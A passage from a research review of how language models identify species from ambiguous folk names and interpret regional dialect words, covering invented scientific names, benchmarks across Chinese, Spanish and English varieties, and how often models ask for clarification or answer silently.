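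The accuracy figures exclude the 27 unsettled cases. One of them is *Schaumwurm* ("foam worm"), which appears in a book from 1858 with the scientific name *Cercopis spumaria*. The scientific name seems to be an old one for the meadow spittlebug, but neither GBIF nor any other source the researchers checked lists it or the German name. The expert could leave such a case open, but the system had no option to do so.

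Many of the wrong answers were close. For example, the system linked *Saatgans*, the bean goose, to the greylag goose, which belongs to the same genus. With Llama 3.1, it got the genus right in 89 percent of cases and the order, a much larger group, in 98 percent. It identified 87 percent of the birds but only 48 percent of the insects, although the test included just 23 insects. Some passages give an old scientific name beside the German one, so these scores don't measure knowledge of folk names alone.

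### Invented names

A model that can't match a name to a species may invent a scientific name. Botanists at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh saw this when they gave an early version of ChatGPT 30 English plant names from a list by the Botanical Society of Britain and Ireland. The plants all belong to the daisy family and include hawkweeds and dandelions that are very hard to tell apart.

ChatGPT made up more than half of the scientific names, even though botanists had told it after a first attempt not to make any up. For Beacons hawkweed (*Hieracium breconicola*), it gave "Hieracium beaconsense", a name that has never existed. For fleshy-leaved hawkweed, it gave "Hieracium fleshy-leaved", with only the genus in Latin.

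Some of the guesses were the names of real plants. For wide-stalked dandelion, ChatGPT gave *Taraxacum platycarpum*, apparently because *platy-* suggests something wide, but that species grows in Japan and Korea. A mistake like this is harder to catch than "beaconsense" because anyone who looks up the name will find a real dandelion.

This was an informal test of a model that is now very old, and it used rarely discussed names such as Beacons hawkweed, which has only one referent. ChatGPT failed because it didn't know the plants, so the result can't show how it would handle a familiar name with several referents, such as "bluebell".

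No one seems to have published the same test on a current model. The nearest recent evidence is *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600* (2026), which tested 31 models and settings in May 2026 with 600 questions in Chinese. Every model got at least 197 of the 200 general questions right. The six best models got at least 97 percent of the ordinary specialist questions right, but they got between 63 and 90 of the 100 hardest questions right. Many of the hardest questions describe a plant's features and ask for the name of a rare genus.

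One of the questions described a plant in the mint family with two stamens. The answer was *Mosla*, but 30 of the 31 models got it wrong. A typical wrong answer was *Salvia*, the sage genus, and the other wrong answers printed in the study are also real genera. These questions aren't about folk names, but if newer models make the same kind of mistake with folk names, checking that a scientific name exists will catch few of their errors.

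The Edinburgh botanists worry that invented names could spread. Before their test, Google's automatic translation of a Chinese webpage had turned a poppy's Chinese folk name into "Meconopsis jiajinshanensis". The page gives the plant's real name, *Meconopsis balangensis* var. *atrata*, but someone began using the false one in an online discussion about exchanging seeds.

The garden coordinates a worldwide list of plant names. It has to keep track of false names, which it calls "zombie names", because they tend to come back after botanists have dismissed them. It expects language models to produce many more, which could end up in environmental assessments, shipping documents and the training data of later models. The poppy is one case that shows this can happen, but not how often. The garden thinks the only real solution is an official global register of scientific names.

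Wang (2026), in *A cross-domain tropical species dataset with Chinese vernacular names*, describes a check meant to keep invented names out of the dataset. The dataset covers 410,499 tropical species that people grow, keep or trade, and 99.5 percent of them have a Chinese name. Some names come from published Chinese works and checklists, and others were proposed by language models.

For each of these, the model must supply an English name along with the Chinese one. A program then checks whether established databases list that English name for the same species, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation. If it finds an exact match, it adds the Chinese name to the dataset, labeled as proposed by a model. Otherwise it rejects the name, even if the English name is a reasonable paraphrase or several models proposed the same thing.

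The match is evidence that the model identified the right species but, as Wang acknowledges, it doesn't show that the Chinese name is correct. A model could pass by pairing a well-known English name with a Chinese name that nobody uses. The check also doesn't look for other species with the same Chinese name, so it can't detect homonyms. Wang lists an independent review of at least 500 names by Chinese-speaking taxonomists as the main remaining task. Until that review is done, the 99.5 percent figure measures the dataset's completeness rather than its accuracy.

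### Other languages and scripts

Looking names up first works only if the database contains them. Wang estimates that GBIF has a Chinese name for about 4 percent of the species in the tropical dataset, though the true share could be half or twice that. The species with Chinese names are presumably among the better known, so a lookup would answer more than 4 percent of people's questions. But it would probably leave far more to the language model than the German lookup did.

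Models can also fail to match most folk names to species, even when the task involves only text. *FishNet++* (Khan, Radwan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on the names of 35,133 fish species. The model gave the correct scientific name for 3.6 percent of the common names, and did equally badly when asked for common names from scientific ones. On a standard set of 200 bird species, it scored 40 percent.

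Most of those fish are obscure, and much larger models exist, so the 3.6 percent is weak evidence of how a leading chat model would handle "cod". The scoring accepted any of a fish's common names when the model translated from the scientific name, but it accepted only one species for each common name. A model that named another fish with the same common name would have been marked wrong.

Tests with pictures help separate failures to recognise an organism from failures to name it, because researchers can keep the picture and change only the language. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, Peinl and Tischler (2025) asked openly available models to name animals typical of Germany. Llama 3.2 Vision got 59 percent right in English but only 28 percent in German. On cars, which have the same names in both languages, it scored 91 and 88 percent. The model therefore recognised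 many animals that it couldn't name in German, although German is one of the best-documented languages.

The gap can be even wider for local names in Bangladesh. Nazim-E-Alam, Rahman and Morol (2026), in *IchthyoNoma*, used 10,321 pictures of seven freshwater fish from two collections. Their main model, BioCLIP2, specialises in organisms. It picks whichever of the seven names best matches a picture, using the same kind of numerical comparison as the trained linkers. The researchers kept the pictures the same and changed only the type of name:

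| Type of name | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72% | 65% |
| Scientific | 70% | 69% |
| Local name in Latin letters | 36% | 38% |
| Local name in Bengali script | 16% | 8% |

When the names are in Bengali script and each of the seven fish counts equally, BioCLIP2 scores 14 percent on both collections, no better than guessing. Jina CLIP v2, a multilingual model, scores slightly higher on the same measure, at 22 and 16 percent, but does much worse than BioCLIP2 with the English names. A Bangladeshi user could therefore get poor answers from a model that performs well in an English test of the same fish.

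One of the local names, *koi*, refers to the climbing perch in Bangladesh but usually to an ornamental carp in English. A model that learned the word from English text might look for the carp. The overall scores don't separate the effect of homonyms like this from that of unfamiliar names like *pabda* and *mrigal*, which could also explain the poor results in Latin letters.

Accuracy also varied between scientific names for the same species. Biologists sometimes move a species to another genus, which changes the first part of its name. When Nazim-E-Alam and colleagues replaced *Catla catla* with *Gibelion catla*, another name for the same fish, BioCLIP2's accuracy on the second collection rose by 5 percentage points. A third name, *Labeo catla*, lowered it by 3.5 points. Translating a folk name into a scientific one removes most of the ambiguity for a biologist, but a model's accuracy may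 still depend on which scientific name is used.

### One folk name per species in image datasets

Some of these weaknesses may come from the labels on training pictures. Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren (2025) point out in *CrypticBio* that existing biodiversity image datasets keep only one folk name for each species. For example, Canadians call *Perisoreus canadensis* the Canada jay, but in the United States it has commonly been called the gray jay. A dataset that keeps one name has to drop the other, so the dropped name appears less often in a model's training data. CrypticBio, which covers 67,000 species, stores a list of English names from different places instead.

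Marking answers against a single label also causes problems. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models using common names from GBIF, some of which turned out to be Swedish, Danish or Norwegian. A correct English answer would have been marked wrong in those cases. The researchers replaced the foreign names with English ones and, for scientific names, accepted synonyms such as *Felis concolor* for the puma. Even with these changes, accuracy fell from 72 percent for the phylum, a very large group such as the molluscs, to 12 percent for the scientific name.

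*MIRAGE* (2025), a test based on farming and gardening questions, collects as many valid names as possible for each organism from six databases, including GBIF and Wikipedia. These include old scientific names and folk names in several languages. A model that answers *Phytolacca americana* can therefore get credit when the reference answer is "pokeweed".

Longer lists of accepted names solve the problem of synonyms, but not of names that several species share. If the lists for the European robin and the American robin both included plain "robin", that answer would count as correct for a picture of either bird, even if the model couldn't tell them apart.

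## Words whose meaning depends on region or dialect

The meaning of many words depends on where the user comes from, so even a complete list of the names for each species would not be enough for a model to identify what a particular user means. The Chinese phrase *ti qiu* usually means "to kick a ball", but in Singapore and Malaysia it can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. Someone there who remembers enjoying a cup of *ti qiu* in a *kopitiam*, a local coffee shop, means the drink.

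To understand "a cup of *ti qiu*", a model has to know that *ti qiu* can mean Milo in Singapore as well as football. Otherwise, it might infer from "a cup of" that the phrase refers to a drink, but not which one. The model also needs a clue to where the user is from. "Is *ti qiu* good for children?" could be about football or Milo, and nothing in the question points to Singapore. Finally, the model has to give the clue more weight than the most common meaning. It may know both meanings, see the word *kopitiam* and still answer about football, much as entity linkers often choose a famous namesake against the evidence.

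All three failures can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies. A dictionary would help a model that never learned the local meaning, but not one that learned it and fails to use the clue.

### Regional words in Chinese

The Milo example comes from *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions. People from five Chinese-speaking regions wrote the questions. Most quote a remark and ask which replies show that someone has understood or misunderstood it. In one of the mistaken replies to the Milo question, someone teases the speaker for playing football in a coffee shop. A model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right set of replies.

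| Region | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 61% | 78% | 83% |
| Mainland China | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| Malaysia | 54% | 72% | 78% |
| Hong Kong | 39% | 62% | 82% |
| Singapore | 32% | 58% | 80% |

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, did nearly as well as people on the mainland questions but much worse than they did on the Singapore questions. The Hong Kong questions are mostly in written Cantonese, so they test more than regional vocabulary.

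The models' errors rarely came from a lack of clues about the region. A simple program identified a question's region 94 percent of the time from its vocabulary and surface features alone. Telling the models the region, and that they were experts in its language and culture, helped only a little, raising the accuracy of five models by about 4 percentage points on average for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore.

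Many errors came from misunderstanding local terms. Zheng and colleagues had GLM-4-32B, an openly available Chinese model, explain its answers. It explained the local terms correctly in only 40 percent of the Singapore questions it got wrong. In that 40 percent, it may have failed to use the clue or lacked other local knowledge that the question required.

GLM-4-32B was also badly overconfident. On the Singapore questions, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 66 percentage points on average. A model this confident in a wrong meaning may be less likely to ask the user which meaning they intended.

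The test mixes two kinds of word. Some, such as *karung guni*, Singapore's name for people who collect old household goods, may be unknown to a model. Others, such as *ti qiu*, which means Milo in Singapore and football elsewhere, have several referents. The main results don't score these words separately, so they don't show how often models choose the meaning used elsewhere over the Singaporean one. Models did worse on some subjects, including food, which suggests they may also do poorly on folk names.

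Direct tests of words whose meaning changes between countries seem rare in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. For Portuguese, *P3B3* (2026) measures whether models write in the European or the Brazilian variety, and *ALBA* (2026) includes questions about telling the two apart and about local words within Portugal. For Spanish, *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025) argues that a word's meaning can depend on the country, but its table of examples lists different slang words for "friend", which is the opposite case, where one meaning has several words.

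False friends, words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, are a close parallel. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) found that most models of the time did very badly on them. The models had more trouble with Indonesian and Malay, which are very similar, than with Indonesian and Tagalog. Dialects of one language are often even more alike, so models could well have the same difficulty with them.

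### Spanish vocabulary in 21 countries

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on regional vocabulary. Its test draws on a database of 934 items, mostly everyday concepts, for which local linguists marked the main words used in each country. For a car, the database lists *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. Spain mainly uses *coche*, while Argentina uses *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*.

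Kawasaki told ten models that they came from a particular country and tested them in two formats. In the yes-no format, Kawasaki described a thing and asked whether the model would usually use a given word for it. In the multiple-choice format, the model had to select every word it would use from all the words in the database for that thing.

The multiple-choice score measures how far the model's picks overlap with the linguists' list. The basic overlap, *J*, is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. Random picks also overlap sometimes, so the final score corrects for the overlap expected by chance, *E*:

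adjusted score = (*J* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

If a model picks *auto* and *carro* for Argentina, one word is on both lists and four are on at least one, so *J* is 0.25. *E*, the value for two random picks from the six words, is also about 0.25, so the model scores 0. If it picks *auto* and *coche*, *J* is 0.67 and the score is 0.56.

GPT-4o did best on multiple choice, with an average of only 0.35, and the weakest model scored 0.21. Always picking the first few words on the list would have scored 0.14. GPT-4o was also the most accurate on the yes-no questions, at 70 percent, where the correct answer was yes half the time. Yes-no scores partly reflect a model's tendency to agree. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to almost everything, although its multiple-choice score was in the middle of the group. The ten models include none of the strongest ones from late 2026, so the gaps between countries are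 more informative than the absolute scores.

The next table lists the multiple-choice scores of seven countries, averaged over the ten models, alongside two possible explanations. The first is the amount of text from each country in a large web corpus, in billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The second is how much the country's vocabulary differs from Spain's, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no shared words).

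| Country | Text (billions of tokens) | Difference from Spain | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Argentina | 12.8 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Mexico | 10.8 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Chile | 6.6 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Cuba | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Costa Rica | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Scores are only loosely related to the amount of text. Spain has the most text and the highest average score, but Chile has the fourth most text and scored lowest with every model. Equatorial Guinea has the least text of all 21 countries and the third-highest average. An earlier test with 30 questions, *It's the same but not the same* (2025), found a strong link between text and scores, but it divided the Spanish-speaking world into only seven areas.

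Kawasaki found that yes-no scores were generally more closely related to the amount of text, and multiple-choice scores to how much a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's. Equatorial Guinea shares much of its vocabulary with Spain, so a model could do well there by answering as if the question were about Spain. But similarity to Spain doesn't explain all the scores either. Cuba's vocabulary is the closest to Spain's, yet Cuba scored lower than Costa Rica, whose vocabulary is among the most different. With only 21 countries, such patterns are tentative. Chile's scores are so uniformly low that the database may be partly responsible, and Kawasaki acknowledges that the database's labels may contribute to the gaps.

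This test measures whether a model knows the names for a thing, but a model reading a user's question has to work out which thing a name refers to. For instance, some Spanish speakers call a car a *máquina*, the ordinary Spanish word for "machine". A model that doesn't know which countries use the word this way is likely to misread them. A model that does know could still take the word to mean "machine" in a question, and the test would not detect that.

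### Dialect words in requests for pictures

Some misreadings are easy to see in image generators, because a model that misunderstands a word draws the wrong thing. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tested 17 image and video models on six varieties of English: Standard American, African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "eggplant" and the Indian English "brinjal". Speakers of each dialect checked that the prompts in each pair meant the same thing.

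Short prompts have at most about six words, as in "a sotong on a counter", where *sotong* is Singaporean English for squid. Detailed prompts have at least about nine and give more hints, as in "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral". An automatic scorer rated how well each result matched the standard prompt, and its ratings agreed closely with people's. With short prompts, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 81 for the standard versions of the Indian English prompts and 47 for the dialect versions, a drop of 42 percent. Averaged over the five dialects, the models' drops fell in these ranges:

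| Type of model | Short prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 18–33% | 11–21% |
| Video | 20–47% | 14–32% |

British words usually caused the smallest drops, and Chicano and Indian words often caused the largest. Even gpt-image-1, one of the most robust models tested, dropped about 26 percent on short prompts in each of those two dialects, compared with 5 percent for British English.

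These figures combine words that a model has never learned with words that also have a standard meaning. "Brinjal" is in the first group, since it is just another name for the eggplant, while "whip", which means a car in African American English, is in the second. Zhou and colleagues report that models tend to follow the standard meaning of words in the second group, even in the phrase "a man driving his whip", but give no error rate for these words.

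They do separate the two groups when they look at training data. For words that also have a standard meaning, they read examples from two large public datasets and noted which sense the writer intended. The dialect sense made up 26 and 15 percent of the British examples in the two datasets, at most 3 percent of the African American ones, and about zero for the other three dialects. A model trained on such text would see these words often but rarely learn what they mean in Chicano, Indian or Singaporean English.

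Like the AmbER sets, DialectGen also leaves out the hardest cases, those where the context doesn't settle the meaning. The dialect speakers rejected any prompt that could reasonably have another meaning in American English. Their instructions gave the example of a British prompt for "a woman playing football", which an American might take to mean American football. A plain question about a robin's eggs would be rejected for the same reason.

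Zhou and colleagues propose retraining the text encoder, the part of an image model that turns a prompt into numbers. The training pushes the numbers for "brinjal" towards those the original encoder produced for "eggplant". This step alone raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average dialect score from 58 to 78, about the same as its score on standard English. But its score on prompts that used dialect words such as "whip" in their standard sense fell from 73 to 46, because learning the dialect meanings had weakened the standard ones.

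Two further training goals reversed most of the damage. One keeps the numbers for standard uses of these words close to their original values, and the other does the same for ordinary picture captions. With both, the score on standard uses recovered to 71 and the dialect score stayed at 78. The same probably applies to folk names, so a model trained on a regional meaning of "yam" should also be trained on the meaning it had already learned.

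Using a language model to translate prompts into standard English beforehand worked less well. With GPT-5 as the translator, the dialect score rose only to 65. One of the language models turned "a guy feeling blur", where "blur" is Singaporean English for "confused", into "a blurry guy". Another rewrite changed "matha", an Indian English word for a monastery, to "math".

### Dictionaries of dialect

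Retraining an encoder requires a list of dialect words and their meanings, which dictionaries can supply. *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects* (Wong, 2026) compares the volunteer-written Wiktionary with the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The Oxford dictionary labels more words as American or British, but Wiktionary has 1,816 Indian English entries to Oxford's 721, and 450 Malaysian entries to Oxford's 19. Wiktionary also covers Kenyan and Pakistani English, for which Wong found no Oxford entries. Having more entries doesn't make them more accurate, since volunteers can make mistakes.

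A dictionary can supply a missing meaning, but it is less reliable for working out where someone is from. Wong counted how often a dictionary's New Zealand entries appeared in Reddit comments and found them most frequent in the forum for the Philippines. One reason was *para*, which is a New Zealand name for the king fern but also a very common Tagalog word that can mean "for". It appeared about 499,000 times in the Philippine comments and 372 times in the New Zealand ones. A program that treated every *para* as the fern would mistake many Filipino commenters for New Zealanders.

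*Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested language models on words from a dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, Germany. The prompt stated that each word came from Mainz and asked for one definition. If the dictionary gave several definitions, any of them counted as correct. This is a fair test of whether a model knows a word, but it doesn't measure whether the model can tell which meaning a speaker intends.

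### Guessing where the user is from

A model can sometimes infer which meaning a person intends from how they write. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, give the example "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, while "colour" suggests black and white. They gave seven models pairs of questions that differed only in American or British spelling and vocabulary. All seven gave measurably different answers, although the answers in a pair were about 84 percent similar on average. The measure does not show whether each answer suited its reader. The models are now old, and there seems to be no test of current ones for folk names.

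The main argument for guessing a user's region is that it saves them a question. A British user who asks about a robin would probably find it tiresome to have to name their country every time. Refusing to guess can also bias the answer, because the model then falls back on its prior, which often favours American usage.

But spelling is a weak clue. Canadians usually write "colour", and the robins in their gardens are American robins. The earlier example used invented priors of 0.70 for the American robin, 0.25 for the European and 0.05 for any other. Suppose "colour" appears in 15 percent of questions about the American bird, 95 percent of those about the European one and 90 percent of those about the others. A question that uses "colour" then has a 61 percent chance of being about the European robin. The spelling changes which bird is most likely, but a model that silently relied on it would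 be wrong for about four in ten of these users.

Script is a similarly limited clue to region in Chinese. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterizing Bias* that mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia all use simplified characters, so someone in Singapore may write *ti qiu* the same way as someone in Beijing. Traditional characters suggest places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, but models don't always use this clue well. Lyu and colleagues described 110 things and asked 11 models to name them. All the models were more likely to answer with the other region's word when the question was in traditional characters than when it was in simplified ones.

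Whether a phone's location helps depends on the question. Location matters when someone wants to identify a bird on the lawn. A British tourist in Ohio who asks about the robin outside the window is looking at an American robin, even if they use British spelling. For a recipe, the cook's own dialect may matter more, as with the Houston customer who learned the word "yam" in Lagos. These clues conflict most often for migrants and travellers. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some people write British English but live in an American culture, and that others use one of the two varieties but belong to neither culture.

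A model can also guess at more than the meaning of a word. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites earlier evidence that a model's inferences about its users can lead to stereotyping. Someone who writes "brinjal" probably wants the model to interpret it as eggplant, but hasn't asked it to assume anything about their religion, income or diet. A model can avoid much of this risk by using clues about dialect only to interpret the word.

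When a model guesses the user's region, it can also name that region in its answer, as in "In Britain, a robin's eggs are white with brown freckles." A Canadian can then see that the answer is about the wrong country, even without knowing that two birds are called robin.

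## How often models ask, hedge or choose silently

Researchers have measured how often models hedge or ask what the user means, but they used general questions, many about films, sport and history. There seems to be no benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for folk names, so the results apply to names like "robin" and "yam" only by analogy.

### How researchers build tests of ambiguity

Several later tests reuse questions from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Hired online workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as few words as possible. For the development and test questions, two workers did this separately and a third checked their lists.

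A question counts as ambiguous if its final list has more than one answer, and more than half of the development and test questions met that condition. Many of them seem clear until someone looks up the answer. One example is when the first Harry Potter film came out. Wikipedia lists the London premiere on 4 November 2001 and the cinema release on 16 November.

Finding every reading is hard. When two workers handled the same question, their lists matched with an F1 score of only 61 out of 100. A question labeled "clear" may therefore still have a second answer that the workers missed. A worker who had never heard of the European robin could easily label the question about eggs as clear if the search returned the American bird's page.

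To get full marks, a model has to return the same answers as the workers, each with a suitably rewritten question. The basic score combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answers that are on the list, and recall *R*, the share of the list that the model found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the list for the robin question has two answers and a model gives only "blue", *P* is 1 and *R* is 0.5, so the model scores 0.67. A model that describes both birds' eggs scores 1. A model that asks "Which robin?" scores 0 because it has given no answer. Min and colleagues chose this design because they wanted users to get a complete answer at once instead of a follow-up question.

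In a sample of 100 AmbigQA questions, 23 percent had an ambiguous reference to a person or thing, the closest category to folk names. One was about Clay Matthews's career sacks, and two American football players have that name. Ambiguous references to events were more common, at 39 percent.

Other datasets do reward asking. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) combines seven existing datasets into about 12,000 questions. Four language experts checked each item, and a fifth settled disagreements. Models have to classify each question as ambiguous or not and, separately, write a clarifying question. People then judge whether that clarifying question would help.

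Two of CLAMBER's eight categories resemble the ambiguity of folk names. The "lexical" category covers words and names with several meanings. It draws on the AmbER sets, which include the two Abe Lincolns but no organisms, and on words from puns. The "where" category covers questions that leave out a place, but in its example, "Tell me how to reach New York", the missing place is the starting point, which doesn't change what "New York" means.

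The models that Zhang and colleagues tested are now very old. In the lexical category, where half the questions were ambiguous, the ChatGPT of the time correctly classified 59 percent of questions as ambiguous or clear. Across all categories, people found about half of its clarifying questions helpful. Many of the unhelpful ones about words and names were too vague to answer usefully or asked about something the user had already made clear. A model could fail in the same way by asking "What do you mean by robin?" instead of naming the two birds the user might mean.

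*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, along with others that it should. Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", asking a clarifying question, adding a caveat, or answering only part of the question. A small language model classifies each response as abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels in 88 percent of the cases checked.

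The part of AbstentionBench closest to regional names comes from the SituatedQA dataset, whose questions leave out details such as the country. Questions about organisms don't necessarily test ambiguous folk names. AbstentionBench also has questions about real and fictional species, but these test whether the prompt gives enough data about the species, not whether two species share a name. CLAMBER uses invented entities from the same source as these species questions for its "unfamiliar" category.

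Across 20 models, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention ranged from nearly perfect on some datasets to almost absent on others. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, was hardly better than one with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. But instructions describing when not to answer raised abstention without making models much more likely to abstain on answerable questions. How often a model hedges therefore depends partly on its operator's instructions.

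Scores on these benchmarks also mix two kinds of ambiguity that *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates, one visible in the wording and one that takes knowledge to notice. CLAMBER's question "When did he land on the moon?" seems to be the first kind, since any reader can see that a name is missing. Folk names are mostly the second kind. "What colour are a robin's eggs?" looks complete to anyone who knows only one species called a robin, so a model could be good at spotting pronouns with no clear referent and still miss this ambiguity.

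### How often models ask unprompted

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) provides the most direct figures. It tested ten models on 1,000 questions drawn at random from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Six of the models were from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from the openly available Qwen2.5 family. Each model responded first from memory and then with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each response contained an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or more than one of these.

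Nearly every response contained an answer. When working from memory, seven of the ten models answered more than 95 percent of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 86 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, in 4.9 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.3 percent, Qwen2.5-14B in 1.9 percent, and the other seven in less than 1 percent. No model refused more than 2 percent of the ambiguous questions.

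Retrieval, which here meant adding the Wikipedia passages, made clarifying questions even rarer. Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4 percent and Sonnet's to 0.3 percent, and no model's rate rose. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered. If so, a chatbot that searches for "robin eggs" and finds several pages about the American bird may be even less likely to ask which robin the user means.

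The judge had no separate label for responses that stated an assumption or listed several readings, so the 95 percent answer rate may include these as well as silent picks. The next table applies three sets of scoring rules to the robin question. Entries marked "probably" depend on how the judge would read the exact wording.

| Response | AmbigQA | AbstentionBench | Su and Cardie |
|---|---|---|---|
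| Silent pick | Partial credit | Definite answer | Answer |
| Stated assumption | Partial credit | Probably abstention | Answer |
| Listing the readings | Full credit | Probably abstention | Answer |
| Clarifying question | No credit | Abstention | Clarifying question |
| Abstention | No credit | Abstention | Refusal |

The same response can therefore score well in one study and badly in another. Su and Cardie's study would count "Assuming you mean the American robin, they are blue" as a plain answer, even though the wording shows the user that "robin" could mean another bird.

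The instructions probably lowered the rate of clarifying questions too. Su and Cardie asked the models to answer each question directly, a request that chatbot users don't usually make.

The instructions may not have been the whole explanation. In a run with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", which Su and Cardie don't explain, the OpenAI models' accuracy on ambiguous questions changed by at most 4 percentage points. Refusing a large share of those questions would normally have lowered it by more than that, so the models presumably kept answering. The Claude models are listed as version 4.5 in these results but as version 3.5 in the rest of the study, which leaves some doubt about which versions were tested.

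The judge was not fully consistent either. It found an answer in 99.5 percent of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3 percent and no refusals. It should therefore have labeled at least 99.2 percent as answers and nothing else, but it gave only 91.7 percent that label. The errors may all be in that one label, but they affect at least 7.5 percent of responses, far more than the 0.3 percent with a clarifying question. Small differences between models in how often they ask therefore don't mean much.

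### People also guess

Rarely asking for clarification is common among people too. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game. In the game, a builder follows typed instructions from an architect, who can see the target structure but can't place blocks.

Experts marked 16 phrases in these conversations as ambiguous references to objects in the game, such as "the red end" when a row of blocks had two possible red ends. The human builders asked about none of them. When Madge and colleagues gave language models the same conversations up to each of these points, Llama 3.3, the largest model, asked a relevant question about five of the phrases. The other models and prompts produced zero to three relevant questions.

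The comparison is uneven because the models were told that they *must* ask a question if an instruction might be unclear. Even then, the best model missed 11 of the 16 phrases. The numbers are small, and one person judged which questions were relevant.

The builders did ask about other things. The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions, typically about missing details such as the colour or direction of a row of blocks. Builders also often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?". In one conversation, the architect mentioned "the previous one" and the builder picked the wrong block. The architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder corrected the mistake.

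Guessing works well in this game because the architect sees every mistake as it happens. Someone who asks a chatbot about a robin's eggs usually can't check the answer by looking. A builder who acts on one reading and then asks "Like that?" is inviting a correction, which is closer to stating an assumption than to choosing silently.

Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models ask more, which seems to conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench. But Madge and colleagues count Llama 3.3 as a reasoning model, while Kirichenko and colleagues use it as an ordinary model to compare with a reasoning version. AbstentionBench is better evidence about the effect of reasoning training because it compares models before and after that training. Neither study covers the reasoning models of late 2026.

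### Whether models recognise ambiguity

Su and Cardie's title, *Knowing but Not Showing*, makes a stronger claim than that models rarely ask. It implies that the models recognise an ambiguous question and answer as if it were clear. To test this, Su and Cardie also asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of the ten models without Wikipedia passages:

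| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

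GPT-4o called 80 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but almost never asked about them. The 80 percent is weaker evidence than it seems that the model recognised ambiguity, because it also called 62 percent of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would reach 100 percent without recognising anything.

A fairer measure averages a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and on clear ones, so that guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-4o scores (80 + 38) / 2, or 59 percent. The ten models range from 51 percent for Qwen2.5-14B to 62 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most were only slightly better than guessing at telling the two kinds of question apart.

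Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so their requests weren't a response to ambiguity as AmbigQA defines it. Sonnet was the only model that asked more than 1 percent of the time and did so mostly on ambiguous questions.

The wording of the task may explain some of the false alarms. The prompt described each model as an expert at analysing ambiguity and listed ways a question can be ambiguous, such as referring to different things or periods. This encourages a model to look for a second reading, which most questions have if someone looks hard enough. GPT-4.1 judged 52 percent of the questions to be ambiguous even after workers had rewritten them to remove the ambiguity.

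The models may also recognise more than these averages suggest, because some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) reviewed its questions in *What Is a Clarification?* and found errors. One question labelled ambiguous asks for the latest version of the iPhone's software, and its readings are the latest versions in different years. Tang and colleagues argue that "latest" has only one answer. A model that sensibly called this question clear would have been marked wrong.

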